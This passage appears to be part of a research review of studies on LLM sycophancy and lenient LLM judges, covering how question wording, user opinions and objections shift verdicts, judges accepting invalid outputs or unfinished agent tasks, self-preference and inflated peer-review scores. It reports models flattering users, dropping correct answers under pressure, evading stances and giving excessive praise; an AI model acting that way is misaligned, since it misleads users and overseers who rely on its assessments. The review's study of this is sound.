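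Even joy had an effect, so some of the increase may come from having any personal detail in the prompt. Jain and colleagues saw a similar effect with synthetic conversations. Li and colleagues compared each mood with no description rather than with an unemotional one, so they could not separate the effect of emotion from that of personal detail. The difference of about 5 points between loneliness and joy is better evidence that the particular emotion matters.

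In a second test, on posts expressing unpopular opinions, the models seldom switched from disagreeing to agreeing and more often stopped taking a side. When the instructions described the user as angry, the share of GPT-4o's disagreements that turned into no stance rose by 63 percentage points, although GPT-4o had disagreed with fewer than 40 posts to begin with.

An engineer could easily miss this kind of evasion, because a reply that praises three months of hard work, repeats the two accuracy figures and discusses compression in general may sound balanced without saying whether the loss is acceptable. A study that looked only for false praise would also miss it.

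### When the user objects

A user can also reveal an opinion by disagreeing with the model's first answer. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested whether an opposing argument is more persuasive when a user raises it in a follow-up than when the model judges both arguments side by side.

Eight models answered multiple-choice questions on subjects including medicine and logic, and the experiment used cases in which another model had reached a different answer. In the follow-up version, the model gave its own answer, then received the other model's full reasoning as the user's next message. In the side-by-side version, the model received the question and both answers in a single prompt and had to choose the more accurate answer. The table shows how often each model chose the other model's answer.

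| Model | All cases: follow-up | All cases: side by side | Model was right at first: follow-up | Model was right at first: side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.0% | 56.5% | 80.3% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77.9% | 53.4% | 66.7% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 74.6% | 66.1% | 66.5% | 56.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.1% | 40.6% | 49.6% | 25.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.6% | 46.1% | 26.8% | 35.7% |
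| DeepSeek V3 | 36.5% | 31.7% | 27.5% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.2% | 26.5% | 23.5% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 34.4% | 28.0% | 20.8% | 16.3% |

Seven of the eight models gave in more often after a follow-up than in the side-by-side comparison, although the difference was not statistically significant for DeepSeek V3. GPT-4o mini did the opposite. On average, the models abandoned a correct answer 45% of the time after a follow-up and 31% in the comparison.

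The follow-up also made the models correct their mistakes more often, so its effect on accuracy was much smaller. Kim and Khashabi chose the cases so that the model's first answer was right about half the time, and whenever it was wrong, the opposing answer was right. A model that never changed its answer would stay at about 50% accuracy, while the tested models would end at roughly 62% with the side-by-side comparison and 61% with the follow-up. An objection can be good evidence, so giving in to one is not always a failure.

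The style of the objection mattered more than its position. None of the following messages gave an argument for the opposing answer, yet the models adopted it 24% of the time when formally asked to assess it, 54% when the user wrote "Are you sure?" and proposed it as a personal opinion, and 85% when the user simply said what the answer "should be".

The last message might have worked partly because the models took it as an instruction, or as a correction from someone who knew the answer. The formal version, unlike the casual ones, also reminded the model to consider its earlier analysis. So Kim and Khashabi showed that the overall style of the message matters, but not which part of it causes the effect.

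*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured how confident models were in their answers before users objected. When the user named an alternative, most of the models trained beyond basic text prediction gave up confident answers as often as unconfident ones. An engineer therefore cannot assume that a model will keep its verdict after an objection just because it seemed confident at first.

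### How the user states an opinion

Users often include an opinion in their question, even when they aren't objecting to an answer. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, compared 21 ways of stating an opinion. They gave 14 open models about 42,000 factual questions, each with no opinion, a correct opinion or an incorrect one. All the models were more accurate with correct opinions and less accurate with incorrect ones.

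Accuracy depended considerably on how confident the user sounded and whose opinion it was. An unnamed expert's wrong opinion lowered accuracy by 16 points. It made little difference whether the user claimed to be an expert or warned the model that they would evaluate its reply, with accuracy varying by at most 2 points between versions of each claim.

The wording "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" had the largest effect. When X was wrong, it cut accuracy by 29 points, to 28%. But X is a reasonable reply if the model takes the question literally, because the user has just said what "we" think. Some of the drop may therefore reflect a literal reading rather than sycophancy.

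Seo and colleagues also found that larger models were better at resisting wrong opinions but no better at correcting their own mistakes when the question came with a wrong opinion. Resisting a user's wrong opinion is therefore only part of what makes a model reliable.

Models do not always move towards the user's opinion. *AssertBench* (2025) gave models true statements that the user called either right or wrong. OpenAI's o3-mini became more than 35% more accurate when the user called the statements right, and nearly 30% less accurate when the user called them wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku became more accurate in both cases. A test of only the first case would have made Haiku's improvement look like agreement with the user.

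### "A good choice" and "a bad choice"

A question can lean one way even if the asker gives no opinion. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied this in medicine in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, a follow-up to the work on spin by some of the same researchers. They built 6,614 pairs of questions about treatments. Some pairs asked whether a treatment is "a good choice" or "a bad choice" for a condition. Others asked how effective or ineffective it is, or mentioned a friend for whom it had or hadn't worked.

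Eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered the questions using abstracts of clinical trials. Both questions in a pair came with the same abstracts, so differences in evidence could not explain differences between the answers. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled each answer by whether it implied that the relevant medical outcome was higher, lower, the same or uncertain with the treatment. Two answers counted as agreeing if they had the same label.

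For comparison, Yun and colleagues also asked the positive version of each question twice. The table gives the average agreement across the eight models. The first three rows use technical medical terms, and the last uses everyday language.

| Questions | Same question twice | Opposite wordings | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All technical questions | 76.2% | 72.0% | 4.2 |
| Single questions | 75.4% | 72.4% | 3.0 |
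| Four-turn conversations | 78.4% | 70.7% | 7.7 |
| Plain-language questions | 75.5% | 71.9% | 3.6 |

The average effect is modest and much smaller than the noise. Out of every 100 pairs with opposite wordings, 28 disagreed, compared with about 24 of every 100 when the question stayed the same. When a patient gets two conflicting answers, the wording is usually not the cause. Still, the effect is unlikely to be due to chance, because agreement was lower with opposite wordings in all eight models and the overall difference was highly statistically significant.

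Some of the noise may come from Gemini's labels rather than from the models' answers. On a harder but related test, Gemini chose the right label 66.7% of the time. Yun and colleagues did not systematically check its labels against human judgments in their own experiment. If Gemini sometimes labels equivalent answers differently, true agreement is higher than the table shows.

Agreement is also an indirect measure of how far the verdict moves. Suppose a model can give only two verdicts, and gives one of them with probability *p* under the first wording and *q* under the second. Agreement between the two wordings is then (*p* − *q*)(2*p* − 1) lower than agreement between two runs of the first wording. In the engineer's example, *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.7, so a shift of 10 percentage points in the verdict lowers agreement by only 6 points.

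The agreement measure completely misses the effect of wording when the model is undecided. Suppose a model calls a treatment effective 50% of the time under the positive wording and 20% of the time under the negative one. The wording clearly matters, yet an answer to the positive wording agrees with a second answer 50% of the time, whichever wording the second one uses. The 4.2-point difference is small, but it could therefore hide larger shifts on the questions where the evidence is least clear.

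Agreement also does not measure which way the verdicts moved, so the published averages do not show that asking about "a good choice" produced more favourable answers. Yun and colleagues did not repeat the negative questions, so some of the difference might arise because models answer questions like "How ineffective is this treatment?" less consistently.

The wording mattered most for questions about how effective or ineffective a treatment is. Yun and colleagues suggest that these questions require the model to weigh the evidence for itself, which leaves more room for influence. The engineer's question about whether compression is effective requires a similar judgment, although nobody has shown that it is equally sensitive to wording. Using plain language instead of technical terms made no detectable difference to the effect.

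The difference was larger in conversations where the user kept pushing in one direction. The user first asked how effective or ineffective the treatment was, then mentioned a friend's experience and online testimonials. The user then suggested a decision and finally thanked the model for recommending or discouraging the treatment, whether or not it had done so. For most models, the gap between the two conditions grew as the conversation went on. GPT-5.1 and HuatuoGPT-o1 8B, one of the two medical models, were exceptions.

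The longer conversations changed more than the wording, however. They added a new claim, the friend's experience, though this is weak evidence beside clinical trials, and each reply became part of the context for the next. The difference of 7.7 points therefore measures the combined effect of leading questions, anecdotes and the model's earlier answers. That combination is realistic, since an engineer hoping for good news may press for it over several messages.

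### Questions that name an answer

The medical study measured only agreement, so it couldn't show whether a leading question made the answers worse. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) used cases with known answers from law, finance, medicine and a simulated household robot. In one legal case, a person wants to sue a chain whose local shop has closed, and the correct category is "courts". The leading question is whether this is a courts question in one version and whether it is a consumer question in another.

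Nine open models chose from four categories. When the question named no category, the models were right 55% to 62% of the time. The table shows the results for four of the models when the question named one category but added no evidence.

| Model | Question names the right category | Question names a wrong category |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 89.5% | 29.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.6% | 47.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 34.3% |
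| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 61.0% |

The smaller Llama model tends to give whatever answer the question suggests, which is mostly why it looks better than the larger model when the suggestion is right. When the suggestion is wrong, the smaller model's accuracy falls by 50 points, compared with 6 for the larger one. Anyone who tests models only with questions that suggest the right answer could therefore choose the less reliable model.

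Kim and colleagues also report that misleading evidence did much less harm than naming a wrong category. But in their legal example, the question with misleading evidence still names the correct category, and this hint may partly explain the result. The result therefore does not show that models can safely ignore misleading evidence.

The models answered 52% to 61% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, but no model answered every version of even one case correctly. The second result is less bad than it sounds, because each case had about 63 versions on average, and a model that does little better than guessing would almost certainly get at least one wrong. A bare "yes" or "no" can also be ambiguous for some versions, such as "This is not a courts question, correct?" Results for a single pair of opposite questions would be easier to interpret.

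A single comparative word can also influence the answer. In *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) wrote 300 arithmetic problems in which two people spend money, time or some other quantity. The model had to say whether the second person's total was more than, less than or equal to the first person's. Some prompts kept the quantities the same but added a cue, such as a question about whether one person spent more or a remark that this person often does.

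Shafiei and colleagues tested six models in May 2025 and measured errors in each direction separately. For example, they calculated how often each model answered "more" on problems where that was wrong. This helps distinguish a bias toward "more" from random errors. Even when the prompt began with a neutral question, the rate ranged from 26% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 93% for the smallest Qwen model.

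A cue word in the prompt usually made the matching wrong answer more common. Models rarely answered "equal" wrongly when the wording was neutral, but with "equal" in the prompt, the rate of this error rose as high as 94%. When the cue came at the end of the prompt, however, Claude Sonnet 3.7 shifted the opposite way. Asking it directly about "more" lowered its rate of wrong "more" answers from 46% to 20%, and a remark containing "less" raised that rate to 58%.

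The design may explain part of this reversal. The published example cues describe the first person, but the answer describes the second. If the first person often spends less, a model might infer that the second spends more, which would mean it is following the cue's meaning rather than repeating its word.

When the models worked through the problem before answering, most error rates fell below 30%. Some of the remaining errors came from reporting the answer rather than from the arithmetic. A model might correctly work out that the second person spent more, then say that the first person spent "less" and give "less" as its final answer. An engineer who asks whether a compressed model lost "less" accuracy than another should therefore read the whole comparison, not just the final word.

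These problems require only a few steps of arithmetic, and the models tested are much weaker than the best ones available at the end of 2026, so the exact error rates are unlikely to apply to current models. The experiment still shows that a question can bias an answer even when the prompt contains all the numbers needed to work it out.

### Verdicts on machine-learning results

A search found no experiments that vary the wording of questions about machine-learning results, though some may exist. The ideal experiment would show a model the same benchmark figures each time but change the question, asking in some trials whether a loss is "negligible" and in others whether it is "serious". It would do the same with "effective" and "ineffective" for a method, and repeat each question to measure how much the answers vary by chance.

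The closest match is *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which used two prompts to ask LLM judges which of two answers was better. One prompt told the judge to be impartial, while the other asked for a fair and unbiased evaluation and added step-by-step instructions. The test covered ten questions, with 20 trials for each judge and prompt. For several questions, changing the prompt changed which answer won the majority of trials.

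Repeating the trials makes this stronger evidence than a single changed verdict. But ten questions are too few to estimate how often the problem occurs, and because of the added instructions, the prompts differed in more than wording. The judges were also comparing two texts, which is a different task from deciding whether a drop in accuracy is acceptable.

The findings from medicine, law and arithmetic therefore apply to the engineer's question only by inference. The inference is reasonable, because the experiments found effects in several subjects and many models. The size of the effect is much harder to predict, because it ranged from a few points in the medical study to 50 points or more for some small models in *Framing QA*, and the studies measured different things.

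### What a changed verdict cannot show

If a model calls the engineer's loss acceptable under one wording of the question and unacceptable under another, at least one verdict must be wrong if the standard is the same, but the contradiction doesn't show which.

The answer to the neutral question may also be wrong. Suppose a model praises a poor argument when the user expresses no opinion, and criticises it when the user claims to dislike it. Sharma and colleagues' experiment would correctly record a shift towards the user's opinion, but the criticism would still be the more accurate verdict. Comparing the two replies does not measure the quality of the work or what one could expect of the person who did it, and *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) argues that whether praise is excessive depends on both.

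Experiments with known answers avoid this problem because they can show whether a shift made the model more or less accurate. But most of them use questions with a single correct answer, such as a legal category or the result of a calculation. The engineer's question has no single correct answer without a stated standard.

Two wordings of a question may also differ slightly in meaning. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) notes that different answers are not evidence of failure if people could reasonably interpret the wordings differently. For example, a compression method can be neither good nor bad, so a model that answers "no" to both "Is this a good choice?" and "Is this a bad choice?" may be rating the method as mediocre. Yun and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing what the answers implied about the medical outcome instead of comparing "yes" and "no".

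Even when the asker's apparent opinion caused a shift in the reply, people might not call the reply sycophantic. Batzner and colleagues point out that research on sycophancy has not examined how people perceive the replies. Someone might see a gentler reply to a distressed user as considerate if it still contained the criticism, and as dishonest if it left the criticism out.

Finally, these experiments cannot detect a favourable bias that stays the same for every asker and every wording, such as a tendency to call every loss negligible.

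## Model verdicts tested against independent answers

To detect that kind of constant favourable bias, researchers need cases where they know the right verdict or where people have judged the same work separately. They can then count the verdicts that are too favourable and those that are too harsh.

### Judges that rarely reject

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared models' verdicts with those of human experts on feedback for school programming exercises. Fourteen language models corrected 366 faulty Python programs that students had written for 69 assignments, and commented on the mistakes. The same 14 models then classified every comment as valid or invalid. Human experts classified the comments from six of the models, counting a comment as invalid if it was incorrect or referred to code that the student had not written. They found about 7.6% of these comments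 invalid.

A judge's true positive rate is the share of valid comments it accepts, and its true negative rate is the share of invalid comments it rejects. Most of the judges had a true positive rate above 96% and a true negative rate below 25%, so each of these accepted more than three quarters of the invalid comments. More than a quarter of the invalid comments were accepted by all 14 judges.

Suppose 80 of 100 outputs are correct, and a judge has rates of exactly 96% and 25%.

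| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 76.8 | 3.2 | 80 |
| Incorrect outputs | 15.0 | 5.0 | 20 |
| All outputs | 91.8 | 8.2 | 100 |

The judge accepts about 92 of the 100 outputs, including 15 that are wrong. An accepted output is 84% likely to be correct, barely more than the 80% for an output picked at random. A rejection is more informative, because only 39% of rejected outputs are correct. If only 20 of the 100 outputs were correct instead of 80, the judge would still accept 79, so a 60-point drop in the share of correct outputs would lower the acceptance rate by only 13 points.

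Overall accuracy hides the problem when most outputs are good. On the programming comments, this judge would be right about 90.6% of the time, compared with 92.4% for accepting every comment without reading it.

AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, the research group's own summary of the study, describes such a judge as "essentially rubber-stamping everything". That is slightly too harsh, because the judge in the table rejected 25% of the invalid comments, while one that accepted 96% of comments at random would have rejected only 4% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was both stricter and better at telling valid comments from invalid ones. It rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones. Its acceptance rates for valid and invalid comments differed by 37 points, compared with 21 for the judge in the table.

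The largest error by any single judge was unfavourable. The judges' estimates of the share of Qwen Coder Plus's comments that were valid ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%, while the experts found 92.8%. The instructions may also have influenced the results, since they included a worked example with the verdict "valid".

### Correcting for lenient judges

The common remedy of taking a majority vote among several judges does little to correct a bias they share. A majority vote of the 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of the invalid comments. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues tried a minority veto instead, which rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 judges do. It accepted 95.5% of the valid comments and rejected 30.9% of the invalid ones. For each of the six models the experts had checked, the veto's estimate of the share of valid comments was within 2.8 percentage points of the experts' figure. The majority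 vote was off by up to 14.8 points, or up to 4.8 after the researchers repaired verdicts that the judges had returned in an unusable format.

The veto still accepts more than two-thirds of the bad comments. It estimates the number of valid comments well mainly because its errors cancel out. If 924 of 1,000 comments were valid, it would wrongly reject about 42 and wrongly accept about 53. If only half were valid, it would accept 82% of all the comments. The four-vote threshold suits this particular mix of comments, and the researchers needed the experts' answers to find it.

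Their second correction starts from an equation. If *g* is the true share of good outputs, then:

share accepted = *g* × true positive rate + (1 − *g*) × (1 − true negative rate)

Anyone who knows the judge's two rates can solve this for *g*. In the example above, an acceptance rate of 91.8% gives the correct 80%. But the result is sensitive to errors in the rates. If the true negative rate were 20% rather than 25%, the same acceptance rate would imply that only 74% of the outputs were good.

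Jain, Ahmed and colleagues jointly estimated the shares for 14 models and two rates for each of 14 judges. They used the 196 acceptance rates from every judge assessing every model, and penalised estimates that departed from the experts' answers. With no expert answers, the largest error averaged 15.8 points. The method matched the best vote when it had expert answers for one model, and when it had them for five, the error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points.

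The experts had found between 86.5% and 95.4% of comments valid, depending on the model. Because that range is narrow, ignoring the judges and guessing the average of the other five models would have been off by only 2.3 points on average. The regression roughly halves that error, which is useful but a smaller improvement than the drop from 15.8 points.

The method assumes that a judge's error rates stay the same whichever model it assesses. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds a judge's error rates into its estimate, but lets them vary between groups of outputs. Both methods correct a total over many outputs, so the engineer can't use them to check whether one particular "yes, this is effective" is right.

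### Judges from 2026

Newer judges still lean towards acceptance, although they make fewer errors on some tasks. *OSReward* (2026) tested whether judges could tell if an AI system had completed a task on a computer. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one overall and by about two to one for the strongest judges. The most common error was accepting an unfinished task. These ratios depend partly on how many tasks had actually failed, so they cannot be converted directly into a true negative rate.

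*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested judges including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. On one part of its benchmark, seven judges with a basic prompt were right 94% to 98% of the time. The study also reports a "leniency" percentage for each judge. This appears to be the share of the judge's errors that were wrong acceptances, since multiplying it by the number of errors always gives a whole number. If so, 67% to 97% of each judge's errors were favourable.

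A judge's leniency, the share of its errors that are wrong acceptances, can fall even when it accepts no fewer bad outputs. When DeepSeek V4 Pro received longer instructions, its leniency fell from 83% to 29%, but its total errors rose from 23 to 76. These figures imply that wrong acceptances rose from 19 to 22 and wrong rejections from 4 to 54.

The judge's task also matters. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), language models explained why a system had denied a request when there were several reasons for the denial. The researchers could check exactly whether changing the facts named in an explanation would get the request approved. Three judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a score of 4 or 5 out of 5, which counted as correct.

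Those ratings of correctness hardly distinguished explanations that would work from ones that wouldn't, with an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.62. AUROC is the chance that a judge scores a random good case above a random bad one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna reached 0.97 and Gemma 4 31B reached 0.92, but Qwen3.8 27B reached only 0.67.

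An explanation can include one true reason and omit another, so a high rating for correctness is not necessarily a mistake. But the ratings were barely related to how faithful the explanations were. The engineer's word "effective" is at least as vague as "correct", while "Will this model pass the clinic's test?" is about a specific outcome.

### Favouring one's own answers

A judge may also favour its own answers. This is hard to measure, because a strong model's answers may deserve the high marks it gives them. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used human ratings to separate favouritism from deserved marks. Nine models answered 596 prompts and then rated all the answers on qualities such as completeness and helpfulness. Three people rated each answer on the same scales.

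The researchers then fitted a regression, which in simplified form is:

judge's score = judge's general leniency + *β* × human score + *γ* (if the judge wrote the answer)

Here *β* measures how closely the judge follows the human ratings, and *γ* is the bonus it gives its own answers. In one simulated case, *β* is 0.8 and *γ* is 0.25. If people rate two answers at 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.65 to its own and 0.40 to the other. Another term measures any bonus it gives to answers from its developer's other models.

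GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers a bonus, while two older Claude models gave almost none. Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, especially on faithfulness to the source text. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. The bonuses were small, but most scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, so a bonus of 0.02 could change which of two strong models ranked first.

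A judge can also prefer its own wrong answers simply because it can't solve the problem. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controlled for this by comparing judges with other models of similar ability. On mathematics problems, the measured self-preference shrank by almost 99%. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, it remained statistically significant for seven of the 11 models. So self-preference exists, but comparisons that don't control for ability can greatly exaggerate it.

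Recent model judges may prefer AI writing in general. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026) had people and models rate research proposals written by AI systems and by a human expert. The human reviewers gave the AI and human proposals similar average scores, about 3.5. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 scored the AI proposals roughly one point higher than the human ones, but neither favoured its own developer's model. The four human reviewers often disagreed with one another, so their average is only a rough measure of quality.

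### Spin in medical abstracts

In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun and colleagues asked 22 models whether cancer-trial abstracts contained spin. Each abstract had a version with spin and a version without, so the correct answers were known. The models were right 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time, while some models gave the same answer for every abstract.

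The models also rated how beneficial each treatment was likely to be, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their ratings averaged 3.38 points higher when the abstract contained spin. In an earlier study, clinicians and cancer researchers answered the same question about the same abstracts, and spin raised their ratings by 0.71 points. Even models that identified spin with more than 80% accuracy were affected more than these experts.

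Asking each model to look for spin before rating the treatment cut the average difference from 3.38 to 1.14 points. This prompt helped less on 150 abstracts from other medical fields, for which GPT-4o had written the neutral versions. A smaller difference does not prove that the ratings are better, since a model that gave every treatment 5 out of 10 would show no difference.

The models also kept the spin when they rewrote the abstracts in plain language. Three models rated treatments 2.5 to 4.3 points higher after reading summaries of the spun abstracts. Yun and colleagues did not test lay readers, so the effect on patients is unknown.

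The 22 models are now old. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test with newer ones. Two models rewrote 120 machine-learning papers to give their reported comparisons more or less emphasis, with instructions to preserve the findings. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, then reviewed the rewritten papers. Extra emphasis raised the overall score by about 0.3 points on average, and reduced emphasis lowered it by about the same amount. Newer models are therefore still susceptible, but the figures don't show whether they are less so than the older ones, because the earlier test scored a treatment's likely benefit and this one scored a paper overall.

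### Models that doubt a hypothesis

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) found a lean in the opposite direction. The researchers built about 96,000 test cases from published biological data. A typical hypothesis is that a certain drug raises the activity of a certain gene in one type of cancer cell. The model reads up to 16 results from related experiments and gives a probability that the hypothesis is true. The researchers know the answer from an experiment that they withhold from the model.

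Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.74, but their probabilities were systematically too low. The study scored these probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, and neither model did significantly better.

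Some of this pessimism may come from the study's design. Igoe and colleagues selected the cases so that exactly half the hypotheses were true, a balance the original data did not guarantee. A model that assigns low probabilities to most specific biological claims will look underconfident on such a test, even if those probabilities are sensible elsewhere. Telling the models to start from a 50% chance that a hypothesis was true improved their calibration modestly but made their rankings worse.

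The models also changed their probabilities too much after each new result. When Qwen3 answered without step-by-step reasoning, its changes were about eight times larger than the outcomes justified. The changes made by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were also too large, but by less. A model can therefore start with too much doubt and still give too much weight to a single experiment, such as the one benchmark result the engineer offers as evidence.

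These findings are compatible with the studies of lenient judges because the task is different. The prompts contain no finished work to approve and no author to please, and they require a probability instead of a word such as "valid" or "effective". The results do show that language models are not optimistic about everything.

### Praise measured against the work

*Sycophantic Praise* estimates how much praise a contribution deserves, based on its quality and what could be expected of the user, and counts any praise beyond that as excess. It measures quality using existing benchmarks, for instance by whether an answer to a chemistry question is correct. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told an engineer "Great work!" for solving a simple arithmetic problem. In another, it found a "poetic, contemplative quality" in a meaningless sentence that mentioned the universe and a jumble of balance.

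Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 replies by hand. The table shows how often they judged the praise excessive.

| User's contribution | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Economics questions | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| Chemistry questions | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| Profound-sounding statements | 26.2% | 25.0% |
| Moral reasoning | 49.6% | 29.6% |

Excessive praise was rare when an answer was simply right or wrong and common when the model had to interpret. The exact rates are less certain, including the 41.9% that the study's automatic measure gave for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on moral reasoning.

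The models' praise rose only slightly with the quality of the work. From the least deserving tenth of contributions to the most deserving tenth, estimated deserved praise rose from 0.04 to 8.12, while GPT-5.4's actual praise rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. On this scale the best contributions received too little praise, but the measure does not count too little praise as an error. The lenient judge that accepted 92 outputs in one case and 79 in the other also changed its verdicts little in response to a large difference in quality.

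Adding "What do you think?" to the same contribution raised the rate of excessive praise from 7.1% to 15.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 10.0% to 13.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The engineer's question mixes both kinds of task. The accuracy figures are as objective as a chemistry answer, but the question of whether the loss is acceptable has no correct answer until someone states a standard. The rates for moral reasoning may therefore be a better guide to the risk here than the rates for chemistry, although the study did not test verdicts on experimental results.

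### Scores for machine-learning papers

Peer review is closer to the engineer's field. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, publishes its reviewers' scores, so researchers can compare them with models' scores for the same papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for 50 papers submitted in the 2026 round, and *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) makes it for 300. The first four rows of the table come from the smaller study and the last four from the larger one.

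| Reviewer | Rejected papers | Accepted papers | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3.65 | 5.18 | Mean |
| GPT-5 | 6.41 | 7.29 | Mean |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.03 | 8.00 | Mean |
| Qwen3 | 7.86 | 7.95 | Mean |
| Humans | 4 | 6 | Median |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | Median |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | Median |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | Median |

GPT-5 gave rejected papers higher scores than human reviewers gave accepted ones. Its scores still correlated moderately with the human scores (0.62). Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3 gave almost every paper about 8, and their scores had no detectable relation to the human ones.

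GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did not inflate their scores in this way. Their scores for rejected papers and ordinary accepted papers did not differ significantly from the human scores, and they scored the best papers, which the conference had chosen for talks, lower than people did. But not all recent models are strict. Gemini 3.1 Pro was too generous in every category.

The two studies also used different methods, so it is hard to credit the improvement to newer models. Their instructions differed, and Fichtl and colleagues had the models write each part of the review in turn before scoring. Instructions alone can shift scores a lot. When Li, Wang and colleagues told their reviewers to be strict, the average score fell by 1.36 points.

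The version of the paper that a model reads also matters. Fichtl and colleagues collected the manuscripts as the human reviewers had seen them. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez used PDFs published after the decisions, with the acceptance notices removed, and by then accepted papers had usually been revised. Revision should have raised scores, so it cannot explain why GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave harsher scores to the best papers. It might explain some of Gemini's generous scores for accepted papers, but not those for rejected papers, because the public version of a rejected paper is normally the one the human reviewers read.

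Good agreement with people can also be misleading. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for 504 papers were closer to the average human score than those of a human reviewer set aside for comparison. But individual reviewers vary widely, so even a reviewer who gave every paper a middling score might come closer to the average than most people. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted which papers the conference accepted with an AUROC of 0.71, which is useful but far from perfect.

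A model can find faults in a paper and still score it generously. GPT-5 raised a median of 36 concerns per review, against 11 in human reviews, and covered 46% of the concerns that Fichtl and colleagues classed as essential. Its average score was still 2.5 points above the human average. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated individual criticisms of papers from *Nature* and related journals. On a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, GPT-5.2's criticisms scored 60.0%, against 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. The scientists also found that AI reviewers exaggerated minor problems. An engineer who asks only for weaknesses may therefore get a useful list from a model whose overall verdict would be too favourable.

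Older models can miss plain contradictions too. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 ICLR papers, such as a speed-up that differed between the abstract and the results. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral Large, found 12.1% of them, or 22.2% when prompted to cross-check the numbers and figures. With the ordinary prompt, neither detected any case where the text reversed the direction of a trend. When reviewing unaltered papers from their text alone, both gave average scores between 7.0 and 7.2, whether human reviewers had rated the papers 3.4 or 6.8.

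### How far to trust the human judgments

All these comparisons rely on reference answers from people, who make mistakes. Suppose 940 of 1,000 programming comments are actually valid, and the experts wrongly mark 2% of those as invalid. The "invalid" group would then contain the 60 invalid comments and 19 valid ones, so a perfect judge would appear to reject only 76% of it. Such mistakes make judges look more lenient than they are. But for a perfect judge to appear to reject only 25%, three-quarters of the experts' "invalid" labels would have to be wrong, which is hard to believe.

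Human verdicts on research papers are much less reliable. As Kim, Yoon and colleagues recount, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same submissions independently. One committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted, so a model can't be expected to match the verdict on a single paper. But random disagreement between people largely averages out over many papers, so it doesn't explain why GPT-5 scored 50 papers 2.5 points too high on average.

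"Too high" here means above the conference's usual scale. ICLR rejects most submissions, and its reviewers know roughly what a 4 or a 6 means there. If a model ranks papers sensibly but applies its own, more lenient standard, someone with enough human scores could correct for the difference. That correction would not work for Llama 4 Scout, because its scores carried no information about which papers were better.

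Independent answers are least reliable where quality is a matter of taste. In *Sycophantic Praise*, two experienced schoolteachers who had not seen the study's guidelines also labelled praise as excessive or not. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, they agreed with each other at 0.58 and with the researchers at 0.45 on average. Three people rated answers for Spiliopoulou and colleagues, and their average agreement was only 0.28 on a similar scale, although all three gave the same rating 81% of the time. The score is low because most answers received high ratings, so much of the agreement could have arisen by chance.

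Noisy human ratings can also make a judge seem to prefer its own answers. If those answers are better in some way that the human raters missed, the regression will count the judge's higher scores as bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues checked for this by replacing the human ratings with those of models from other families, and the pattern stayed much the same. This makes human error a less likely explanation, but the human raters and the models could still have made the same mistake.

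## How AI systems describe their own results in use

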